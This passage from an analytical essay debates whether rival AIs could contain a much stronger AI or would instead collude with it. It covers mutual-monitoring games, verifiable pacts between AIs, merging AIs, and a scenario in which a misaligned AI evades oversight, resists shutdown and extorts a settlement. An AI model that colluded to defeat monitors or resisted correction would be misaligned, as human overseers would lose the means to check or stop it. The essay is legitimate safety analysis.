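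Barak then treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it into three uses. Attackers use some of it to do harm, defenders use some to prevent harm, and the rest goes to neutral purposes such as making money. Most countries keep order today because their police forces and armies have more resources than criminals and terrorists. He thinks the same approach could work with AIs as long as the defenders' share is much bigger than the attackers'. He also wants developers to spend a fixed and fairly high share of their computing power on safety, instead of planning to deal with it later.

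He concludes that no absolute level of intelligence makes a misaligned AI fatal to humanity. If it were the only superintelligence and wanted to destroy humanity, it would succeed, but people might well survive if it were one of many and most of the others were working to protect them.

The example of North Korea is only partly reassuring, because much stronger countries have deterred it but not disarmed it. An AI in the same position couldn't rule the world, but it could do terrible damage if anyone tried to shut it down.

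### Whether attack and defense grow together

Barak's argument works best if greater intelligence helps attackers and defenders about equally. Suppose defenders have a hundred times as much computing power as attackers. If better AI makes both sides ten times as effective, the defenders' advantage is still a hundred to one. If it makes attackers a thousand times as effective and defenders only ten times as effective, the two sides are equal.

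Barak accepts that the ratio could shift, but he doubts it would shift without limit. He thinks very large attacks get disproportionately harder, so killing a thousand people at once takes more effort than killing the same number in many small attacks. He also argues that more intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. In his view, better planning might even have prevented Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, because the attackers would have seen that they were unlikely to get what they wanted.

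Barak had suggested that five thousand biologists preparing defenses would have a good chance against fifty trying to cause as much harm as possible. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, Greenblatt challenged him with the case of mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might not recognize them. Greenblatt thought even five thousand biologists might not be enough to keep deaths below 30% of the population. Another commenter thought mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and that people could eventually counter them.

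Greenblatt also pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to kill everyone. Suppose an AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of everyone else's. It would then have about twice as much as all the survivors together, and could outgrow them from there.

Aaron Scher, an AI safety researcher, objected that defenders would have to handle every dangerous technology in time. He imagined an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Stopping it would have been possible in principle, but nobody alive then could have done it. If AI produced ten new threats within a few years, and defenders had a 95% chance of handling each one, they would have only about a 60% chance of handling all ten. Barak's ratio doesn't capture this problem, because a large average advantage doesn't help much against a threat that nobody can counter.

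Greenblatt still agreed with Barak that people might win a war against a hostile AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. But he thought their chances would depend heavily on which AIs they could use, since their own might be misaligned too.

### Whether the defenders are on the right side

Greenblatt's last point is the most serious problem for Barak's argument, because computing power counts as defense only if the AIs using it are trying to protect people. Another commenter agreed that things would probably go well if many independent projects advanced together and most of their AIs were aligned at any given time. But he expected power to be much more concentrated than that. He also thought misaligned AIs would be easier to build, so companies that took the time to align theirs would tend to fall behind.

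Barak replied that customers need AIs they can rely on, which gives companies a reason to spend more on alignment. The commenter wasn't convinced, because an AI only pretending to share its makers' aims could be extremely useful, or at least look that way, until it was too late.

AIs from different companies might also go wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of the five AIs has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that three or more are misaligned is less than 1%. If misalignment would come only from a flaw in a training method that every company uses, the chance that all five are misaligned is 10%. The spread of methods between companies helps Hanson's case by keeping leads small, but it could weaken Barak's case by giving every AI the same flaw.

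### Buterin on everyone else's defenses

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, imagines superhuman AI arriving by 2027 and leading to either a kind of utopia or human extinction by 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions whether everyone else's defenses would stay so weak while the leading AI grew so powerful. He considers engineered diseases, hacking and extreme persuasion, and argues that none would be sure to succeed.

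He assumes that the technology attackers use also gives defenders new tools. If AIs can design a new disease within days, other AIs may be able to design a vaccine about as quickly. Hackers may find more flaws in software, but its developers can look for the same flaws and fix them first. Buterin had made a similar case in an earlier essay. Bitcoinist reported that he predicted a disease five times worse than Covid might one day be a non-issue, thanks to measures such as open-source air monitoring and rapidly updated vaccines.

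One LessWrong reader objected that in *AI 2027*, the best AIs are allied with one another and would be designing those defenses. If a defense threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or make a bad version. The reader thought Buterin's argument needed a world with far more independent AIs than the scenario has.

This is a strong objection within the scenario, but it assumes that the AIs have already joined forces. If they were still competing, one company's AI could check another's work. People can also test some defenses without trusting any AI. For example, a laboratory can test whether an air filter removes particles. Buterin himself has urged people to build protection that doesn't depend on good AIs being in charge.

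Time is a bigger problem. A vaccine design does little good until factories have made billions of doses, and fitting filters in the world's buildings could take years, but an attacker may need to make only a small amount of something that spreads by itself. Defenders also have to obey the law, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, and a hostile AI might need to succeed in only one area. Buterin's argument is much more convincing if people install the defenses before they need them.

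### Miller on keeping power spread out

In Foresight Institute's four-hour discussion *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, Miller, a computer scientist who has spent much of his career on secure software, argued for preserving human institutions and spreading power among many parties as AI develops. Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if nobody can control advanced AI.

Hanson and Barnett mostly predict that power will stay divided, while Miller thinks people should work to keep it divided. His approach is attractive if nobody can be sure that an AI is aligned. If a single AI were in charge of preventing disaster and turned out to have the wrong aims, nobody could correct it. With several AIs and working institutions, a mistake in one of them might be survivable. But Yudkowsky's worry remains, because spreading power among many AIs doesn't make any of them safe.

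They also discussed how well computers can resist a very intelligent attacker. One example was seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. Such a proof rules out whole classes of attack, and an AI can't get around it just by being smarter. Another example was Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that it changes data stored nearby. Proofs about software normally assume that the hardware works as intended, so they don't rule out attacks like this. A coalition that relied on systems like seL4 would still have to worry about whether the proofs' assumptions were true.

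## The view that rivals would bargain with the stronger AI instead of stopping it

People who hold the third view doubt that the four trailing AIs in the five-AI case would stop the leader, even if they were strong enough to do it together.

The rivals might join the leader, as a small country might join a bigger one's war in return for some of the loser's land. They might stay independent and divide the world with it, each strong enough to make the others keep to the agreement. Or each might wait for the others to act first, so that none of them does.

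Rivals could all wait without conspiring, even if none of their AIs were misaligned. Suppose three of the four rivals have to act to stop the leader. If it is stopped, every rival gains 30, including any that stayed out, but each one that takes part loses 10. A rival that acts alone loses 10 without stopping the leader. One that joins three others gets 20, when it could have had 30 by staying out. Joining makes sense only for a rival that expects exactly two others to act. So even if all four companies wanted to stop the leader, they could all wait while it escaped.

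Binding promises would solve this problem, since each rival could promise to act if two others promised the same. But AIs that can make binding promises to one another can also use them against humans.

### Promises that AIs could check

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals alongside humanity, and thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. A superintelligence might be able to tell from another's code whether it would keep a promise. Humans couldn't do this reliably, so they couldn't take part.

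If rival AIs would bargain with the stronger one instead of stopping it, people can't rely on one AI to check another's work. Suppose one AI designs a machine and a second, with entirely different goals, looks for hidden dangers. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approved a harmful design. A checker that could verify this commitment would gain more by approving the design than by warning anyone.

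A small example shows the difference such commitments make. Two AIs, A and B, have different hidden goals, and each is assigned to watch the other. Each can report the other's goals to humans or stay silent. The numbers measure how much each AI gets of what it wants.

| | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A reports B** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

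If B stays silent, A gets 60 by reporting and 50 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 10 by reporting and nothing by staying silent. Whatever B does, A does better by reporting. The same is true for B, so both report and each gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who set AIs to watch one another hope that both will report.

Now suppose each AI can commit to staying silent if the other has made the same commitment, and to reporting if it hasn't. If both commit, each gets 50. If only A commits, A reports and B gets at most 10, so B does best by committing too. Neither can get the 60 that made betrayal tempting, because neither stays silent for a partner that hasn't committed.

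Game theorists have worked out how simple programs can cooperate when they read each other's code before they play. The most basic one cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No other program can exploit it, but it won't cooperate with a harmless program whose code differs from its own by a single character. More sophisticated programs look for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

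Real AIs would be much harder to read. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can inspect them to check whether it is committed to keeping a promise. Peter McCluskey, who blogs about AI, points out that an AI's values may not match any explicit formula, and that other AIs might be unsure what code it was really running and what data it had. He leaves open whether this would cripple their negotiations.

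With the numbers in the table, the check doesn't need to be very good. An AI that pretends to commit and then reports its partner gets 60 if the trick works and 10 if it doesn't, so honesty is the better choice unless the trick works more than 80% of the time. If a successful betrayal got 90 instead of 60, betrayal would be the better choice whenever the trick worked more than half the time. People could therefore make these pacts less stable by offering informers more.

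### Ordinary shared interest

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis finds the argument about reading code plausible but unnecessary. He says the same of the argument that superintelligences would reason so similarly that each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. They could then agree to conspire without communicating.

Ruthenis begins his own argument with human behavior. Oligarchs who hate one another still exploit the same population, and colonizers from hostile nations have cooperated to enslave local peoples. He thinks the powerful can cooperate like this because they can negotiate with one another much faster than the weak can negotiate with them.

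He tells a story about a member of a tribe who tries to play two colonizing nations off against each other by offering one of them to lead the other into a trap. The two nations meet many times before the tribe member's next appointment, and the one that received his offer hints at it to win a point in another dispute. Soon both know his plan, and the nation he meant to trap offers the other a better deal than he can.

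AIs that exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one would have the same advantage. But frequent contact doesn't always lead to conspiracy. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, pointed out to Yudkowsky that prosecutors and defense lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers can't casually exterminate everyone else. That's a fair answer for superintelligences that no longer need people, but AIs that still depend on humans for electricity and chips are more like the lawyers.

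One of Ruthenis's readers objected that some AIs would be at least partly aligned and would naturally side with humans. The misaligned ones might then form an alliance of convenience, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Ruthenis avoids this possibility by assuming that none of the AIs cares about people. If even one of the five did, the others would have to exclude it from their plans and hope it didn't notice.

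### Merging instead of trading

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because neither side knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company's managers may serve their own interests. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AIs could avoid this by building a new AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then handing over everything they owned to it. Each would have to inspect the new AI only while they were building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running.

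If U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each of the original AIs, the new one maximizes

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where w is the weight they agree to give the first AI's goals. The formula looks like a compromise, but it doesn't always produce one. Suppose w is 0.7 and each AI's satisfaction is proportional to its share of the world's resources. The merged AI would then spend everything on the first AI's goals, because every unit counts for more there. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the share instead, the merged AI divides the resources about 84 to 16. AIs that always want more would have to agree on the division itself and build that into the new AI.

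Dai thought a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. The five-AI case would then end with a single AI in charge, even if none of the five ever had much of a lead.

Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson hoped the robots would keep the peace with humans through the same laws they used among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws among themselves.

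He also thought an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging made AIs more powerful, the AIs that were easiest for humans to control would fall behind.

### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AIs from colluding by arranging them in the right way. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists six conditions that help AIs collude and six opposite conditions that hinder them.

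| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| If one refuses | The others can carry on | The plot fails |
| Backgrounds and goals | Similar | Different, often opposed |
| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | Only a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared by all | Patchy |

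He proposes using many specialized AIs instead of one that does everything. Some suggest plans, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose among the plans. Any one critic could expose a plot. If each of ten critics has an 80% chance of going along with it, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. With twenty critics, it is about 1%.

Drexler returned to the subject in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), arguing that people could safely use several superintelligent systems together without trusting any one of them. He thinks developers have good reasons to arrange AIs this way anyway, because a variety of critics will also catch ordinary mistakes. McCluskey thinks the added burden is bearable but doubts that a typical software developer would accept it without widespread concern about collusion. He gave a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas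 would give people enough time to find a more stable solution.

The five-AI case seems closer to the conditions that help collusion. There are only five AIs, and the leading ones have similar designs and learn from much of the same text. They could also communicate over the internet. Drexler's proposal is about what careful people can do with AIs they control, but nobody controls all five.

In an online argument with Drexler, Yudkowsky repeated his example of twenty superintelligences and said there was a certain hubris in expecting to trap entities much smarter than oneself into betraying one another. He said they would probably find a way to cooperate if that left them all better off. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, and that vague claims about smart entities weren't enough.

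Yudkowsky conceded that there would be no formal proof, and that people might get fairly weak AIs not to cooperate. But he asked how anyone would use those weak AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler suggested using them to plan and build defenses. He said the defenders could move first, gather far more resources than any attacker, and limit what future attackers could obtain.

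The main question is therefore whether AIs too weak to collude could still build those defenses. Yudkowsky wanted any such AI to think only about one engineering problem. He considered this safer than having AIs spy on one another, because spying would give them constant practice in thinking about minds and deception.

Another participant thought AIs with different long-term goals would be enemies, since whatever part of the universe one got, the others would lose. The reply was that two AIs facing shutdown would both prefer a coin toss for the universe to getting nothing, so they could gain by getting rid of the humans first. The participant countered that either AI could just as well ally with the humans against the other. The incentives do allow that, but the humans would have to offer something better than the coin toss.

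### Cooperation that comes too late or falls apart

Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with one another much better than people do. But today's AIs can't merge, and he expects their ability to coordinate to grow gradually, so people would see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before it went too far. He thinks humans will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating, and still far from perfect at it.

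One reader pointed out that gradual growth could still end with many AIs acting as one. Barnett agreed about the eventual result but thought the warning would make the problem dramatically easier. How much easier depends on the speed of takeoff. Courts and governments have time to adapt if coordination improves over twenty years, but they may not if takeoff lasts a few months.

McCluskey also expects a delay, because evolution strongly favored humans who could understand other humans, and developers may not emphasize this skill as much in AIs. But he isn't sure what people would do with the extra time. He compares humans to cats, which have trained people to feed them and pay their medical bills. People still cooperate to have cats spayed without giving them a say.

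Another writer thinks misaligned AIs would soon be fighting one another. If one wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with pencils, each is a mortal threat to the other, and new AIs keep arriving. Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs that might win instead triples. After a year, it has a 2% chance of beating humanity but only a one-in-three chance of beating the other AIs, so its overall chance has fallen to about 0.7%. It would therefore do best to attack immediately, despite a 99% chance of failing. People would then see a series of failed attacks. Whenever an AI got close to winning, all the others would have a reason to help humans defeat it.

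The last point is a good argument for containment, but the rest assumes that the AIs can't share. To an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, a guaranteed half of the universe is worth as much as an even chance at all of it, and a war would destroy some of what they were fighting over. So it should prefer to split the universe, if it can trust the other side to keep the deal.

Political scientists have a model for when such deals fail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to conflicts between AIs and people, but the reasoning also works for a leading AI and its rivals. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, a war would leave the leader with 50 and the rivals with 30, so any deal that gives the leader between 50 and 70 is better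 for both than fighting.

Bargaining can fail if the sides disagree about who would win, which may happen because AI abilities are hard to measure. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 80% and the rivals put theirs at 60%, the leader will demand at least 70 and the rivals at least 50, which is more than the 100 there is to divide.

A bargain can also fail because power shifts. Suppose both sides know that in a year the leader's chance of winning will be 90%. The rivals could then expect nothing from a war, so the leader could abandon the old agreement and offer them almost nothing. Unless the leader can commit now to keeping the agreement, the rivals do better by fighting today for an expected 30. A fast takeoff therefore makes bargaining harder, not just containment, because an agreement would be out of date almost as soon as the AIs made it.

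Goldstein adds that a war is easier to limit when both sides have similar things to protect. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so they and humans could struggle to agree on what to spare. This should be less of a problem between AIs, since they all have computers and copies of themselves to protect.

### What humans could offer

Humans could try to offer more than the leader does. In the earlier table, two AIs that can make binding promises get 50 each by staying silent. If humans reliably gave each of them 55 for reporting, even when both reported, both would do better by reporting than by keeping their pact.

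Participants in a discussion of Buterin's essay disagreed about whether people could do this. One thought humans had an advantage because they could make promises through courts and laws they already meant to uphold. AIs plotting to break the law would find it harder to trust one another, much as revolutionaries often turn on their allies after winning. An AI might also be satisfied with far less than half the universe if each additional resource were worth less to it than the last. In that case, a few people might be able to offer it enough.

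The other participant accepted that such offers might work but thought humans probably wouldn't make them. People might refuse to give up a large share of the future, and a few individuals couldn't grant AIs lasting legal rights without a government's help. He expected the AIs to make sure each kept some bargaining power after a takeover, which would make trust less important. Very capable AIs might also accuse one another in arguments too complicated for people to judge, which would make it hard to tell an honest informer from a dishonest one.

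### A scenario with a one-month lead

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes such bargains. In the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, one American company dominated. In this one, the leader, OpenBrain, is only a month ahead of two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and more than six months ahead of a Chinese company, DeepCent. The scenario can show how alliances might form, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are.

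OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and expects its makers to shut it down. It evades their oversight, and a copy of it reaches DeepCent. DeepCent's own AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned. Either AI alone would probably end up powerless against the United States, so they join forces in something like a corporate merger. Each stays loyal because neither can seize power without the other. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 becomes much more capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

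The two trailing American companies also combine, but against the leader, OpenBrain. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the government has Elaris's AI Elara-3 and OpenBrain's AI Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 isn't, but Agent-4 casts enough doubt on Elara-3 to leave the human experts unsure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway and has OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris.

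Agent-4 survives elsewhere and looks for allies among governments that fear American dominance. The United States threatens to punish any country that runs it and sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that accept inspections. Many countries take the American offer, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin using Agent-4.

By December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control much military equipment, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world and expect Elara-3 to surpass them soon. They threaten an all-out attack and propose a settlement. Deep-2 would get half of space, Agent-4 would get a quarter, and Elara-3 would get the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, along with control of Earth. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. The three AIs then design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. While factories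 make the special chips it needs, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The agreement holds, and humanity survives with a quarter of space.

The weaker side gets three quarters of space even though it would probably have lost a war. In the bargaining model, by contrast, a 10% chance of winning is worth less than a tenth of the prize. The weaker side does better in the scenario because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and would rather accept a small share than risk everything, while the misaligned AIs are more willing to gamble. So an AI that is loyal to humans may still make a deal with their enemies, and its concern for humans can weaken its bargaining position.

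The scenario's author thinks the agreement could plausibly have broken down and led to a world war, but wrote it as holding largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's role-playing exercises.

### What weaker powers have done

Countries have faced the same choice for thousands of years. The political scientist Christopher Layne writes that, by a seemingly ironclad rule of modern history, a dominant power provokes the other great powers to unite and defeat it. Napoleon's France is one example.

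But the rule seems to depend on the kind of power. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared alliances over the past five centuries. Great powers often united against the strongest state in Europe. They united much less often against the leading sea power, and more of them allied with it than against it. As power at sea became more concentrated, the opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' land. David Blagden thought the leading sea powers' isolated geography mattered as much as their navies, according to Oxford DPIR's *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*.

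An AI company that sells its services to everyone is somewhat like a sea power, because its customers lose out if somebody shuts it down. An AI that starts seizing other companies' data centers is more like an invading army. If rivals behave as the great powers did, they may tolerate a powerful AI while its company is selling them services and unite against it only when it starts seizing data centers.

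If rivals waited until one AI was close to dominance, it could be too late to stop it. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) found that great powers had systematically united against land powers that were close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leaders. Countries could usually wait safely because armies took years to build. In a fast takeoff, rivals that waited that long might have only weeks left to act.

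Outside modern Europe, states have a worse record of containing a stronger rival. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight cases from more than two thousand years of history and found no general tendency toward a balance of power. A companion book by Kaufman, Wohlforth and colleagues covers ancient China, where the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had formed several alliances against Qin, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals.

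European conquerors also relied on local allies. In 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards besieged the Aztec capital alongside tens of thousands of local fighters, many of them from Tlaxcala. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and probably thought they were uniting against the stronger side. Spain rewarded them with privileges that most other peoples didn't get, but many of these were lost over time. The trailing companies in the five-AI case could make the same mistake if they feared one another more than they feared the leader.

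Real situations like the one in Ruthenis's story about the tribe haven't always ended badly. Ethiopia used rifles from France and Russia to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. Siam gave up territory to both Britain and France but stayed independent between them. Both countries could use what they got from one great power to resist another. Humans could do something similar with rival AIs only if the help really worked for them.

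## What the limits of the human brain show about a gap

All three views assume that AI can become far more capable than people. One common argument for this is that biology limits human intelligence in ways that don't apply to computers. For example, a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which limits the size of the brain. On this argument, there is no reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, calls that level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

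The limits of the human brain are a good reason to think AIs could become more intelligent than humans. They are little help in estimating how large the gap would be on any particular task, and they are no reason to expect one AI to pull ahead of the others.

### The limits, and what lifting them would give

The skull limits the size of the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms in adults and contains 86 billion neurons, while a computer can fill a building. More space would clearly allow more memory, but it's less clear that a bigger brain would think better. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a cow's brain is well over a hundred times the size of a mouse's, yet cows aren't any smarter. Bigger brains need longer connections, so signals arrive later and wiring takes up more of the space. The birth canal, which limits a baby's head size, may therefore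 not be the main limit on human intelligence. AI seems to gain more from size, since larger language models have usually been more capable than smaller ones of the same design.

The human brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20 watts, or 20% of the body's energy at rest. Other great apes have less than half as many neurons and may still spend eight hours a day finding enough food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks humans could get enough energy for larger brains only because they learned to cook. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. That much power allows bigger AIs or more of them, but it doesn't by itself improve their reasoning.

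**Slow signals.** Nerve fibers carry signals at 75 meters per second or less, about four million times slower than light. A signal takes at least two milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters long, and light travels 600 kilometers in that time. A machine wouldn't necessarily think four million times as fast, because its chips also need time to do the calculations. Faster signals would only let it do the same work in less time. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a mathematician, for example, could do a year of her work in about nine hours.

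A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so when a person recognizes a face in half a second, the brain has time for only about a hundred steps one after another. It compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a designer who can run a billion operations one after another each second should need fewer operations in total than one who can run only a hundred. Without this limit, an AI could think better as well as faster, because in some problems each step depends on the answer to the last. Today's AIs still partly have this limit. A large language model typically puts each word through something like a hundred layers of calculation, and for longer chains of reasoning it often writes out its steps, as a person would on paper.

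Human brains can't be copied. Raising and training a physicist takes more than twenty years, and much of what she knows dies with her. A company can copy a trained AI in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. A thousand copies can test a thousand ideas at once, but they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Evolution has had little time to improve human intelligence. Human ancestors went from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 86 billion in about 1.5 million years, and humans went from the first farms to spacecraft in only about ten thousand. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species able to build a civilization would have been only just able to, so humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could have done it. This is the best reason to think that much better thinking is possible, although it doesn't show how much better. But evolution has had far longer to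 improve neurons themselves. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have all ended up with the same basic circuits for tasks like vision and navigation, which suggests there may not be much left to improve in that design.

*Plenty of Room Above Us* lists two further advantages for machines. It predicts that engineers will build them around nearly ideal rules for forming beliefs, and that the machines will inspect and edit their own thinking. Neither prediction fits the leading AIs well. They learned mostly from human writing, probably picking up many human biases, and they can't simply read their own internal numbers and fix what is wrong.

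### Why this doesn't produce a winner

Anyone who cites a limit of the human brain as evidence that rival AIs couldn't stop a far more intelligent one has to show that the limit holds humans back and that AI escapes it. They also have to show that escaping it helps with tasks that bring power, such as designing weapons or running factories, and that it helps one AI more than its rivals.

Copying does well on all of these except the last. Any AI company can copy its AI, which nobody can do with a person, and a million extra engineers would be useful to anyone who wanted power. But in the five-AI case, all five companies can copy their AIs. All five AIs also escape the brain's other limits, such as slow nerve signals, because they all run on much faster chips.

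Something other than the physical limits of the human brain has to separate the leading AI from its rivals. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jake Cannell lists conditions for a runaway AI, including two that would create such a gap. The AI would need a design far better than anything other teams were working on. It would also need enough money or hacking skill to get hold of a very large fraction of the world's AI chips for at least a day. In 2023 Cannell estimated that renting all the top chips would cost more than a million dollars an hour, and guessed that only about a tenth of them were available to rent.

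Lifting the limits of the human brain makes some existing inequalities matter more. A company with twice as many computers as its competitor doesn't normally have twice as many good researchers, but it might once AIs do the research. A lead in chips would then become a lead in skilled labor, and a company that owned more chips than the other four combined could run more AI researchers than they could together. Whether any company will own that many chips depends on the chip market.

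### Is the brain already close to the best possible?

Cannell thinks the brain is a much better machine than the argument assumes. He judges it by *Pareto efficiency*, which a design has if nobody can improve one feature without making another worse. For example, a bigger wing gives a plane more lift but also more drag.

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, the junctions between neurons, using 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A million times less would be about one electron volt, which he considers too little for any ordinary computer to do the same operation reliably, because erasing information always uses some energy. Computers that never erase information could avoid this limit in theory, but he expects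 them to be enormous, fragile or bad at many kinds of calculation.

Research on nerve fibers supports the same conclusion. Doubling a fiber's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. Fibers can't get much thinner either, because below about 150 to 200 nanometers, random movements of single molecules would keep triggering false signals.

A critic who writes as DaemonicSigil had disputed Cannell's earlier claims about efficiency. In response, Cannell clarified that he doesn't think the brain is near the theoretical limit for exotic computers that never erase information. People still dispute whether anyone can build something much better without making it impractically large or unreliable.

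Even if Cannell is right about that, the brain's efficiency only limits what a machine can do with 20 watts, and a superintelligence can use far more power. An early steam locomotive turned coal into work less efficiently than a horse turns food into work, but it still pulled far more.

Cannell's argument is much stronger against a fast takeoff. If software can't be made enormously more efficient, an AI has to improve by using more hardware. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ calculations, and that all the high-end AI chips in the world in 2023 could do about 10²⁶ a day. If the true figure is 10²⁶ and the next level up needs ten times as many, an AI that had seized all those chips would still have needed ten days for its first step. There are many more chips now, but there are also more capable rivals, who own most of them.

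These figures also conflict with Byrnes's guess that one gaming card could train an AI with human ability. Even a high-end chip doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need about thirty years to do 10²⁴. Byrnes could answer that Cannell is extrapolating from the wrong kind of AI. Against this, Cannell argues that evolution and human researchers have kept arriving at the same kind of solution, so a radically better one is probably rare and hard to find.

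### Humans as general learners

Another objection is that humans have already crossed the only threshold of understanding that matters. Chimpanzees will never learn algebra, however long they live, but a motivated person with enough time and paper could perhaps learn any subject. A machine might therefore be faster than people without being able to understand anything they couldn't.

Critics of the idea that humans have crossed a threshold into general learning ask where that threshold is. They argue that if someone with an IQ of 80 couldn't have invented quantum physics in a thousand years, general learning ability comes in degrees, and some could be higher than ours. A chimpanzee comparing itself with an ant might also have concluded that no greater intelligence was possible.

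Being able to understand the leading AI's plan eventually would also help a coalition of rivals very little in a conflict. If they needed two hundred years to work it out, they would have lost by then.

### How much comes from culture

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people owe most of their power to what they learn from one another. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. By this argument, an AI twice as smart as any human would get a bigger share of the technology everybody else has, rather than technology twice as good.

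*Limits to Learning* goes further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". In its account, humans just copy one another much more. The essay has good examples of how helpless clever people are without the right knowledge, such as the Arctic explorers who starved because they lacked the skills of the local Inuit. The claim about chimpanzees is hard to believe, though, because researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and spent years teaching them signs, and none learned language the way a child does.

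The usual answer is that AI acquires human culture with almost no extra effort. Language models have read far more than any person could, and a million copies working together are more like a society than like Alice. Grace guesses that AIs will be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating. She adds that people also get power from their place in society, including their rights and jobs, which they may not give AIs.

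So the point about culture is a weak argument against an AI becoming far more intelligent than humans. It's a better argument against one AI getting far ahead of its rivals, because all five can read the same internet. The more of their ability comes from there, the less any one of them can do that the others can't.

*Limits to Learning* also argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. It asks whether the reader would rather have an IQ of 200, or even 400, than immediate access to every research paper from the next fifty years. The papers look like the better choice, because they contain experimental results that nobody can get by thinking alone. AlphaGo Zero could become superhuman in days because it could play against itself millions of times, but an AI can't practice taking over the world that way.

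That seems right for medicine or engineering. But in a field where most of the work is thinking, an intelligent enough AI might be able to write those fifty years of papers itself.

### How much room there is

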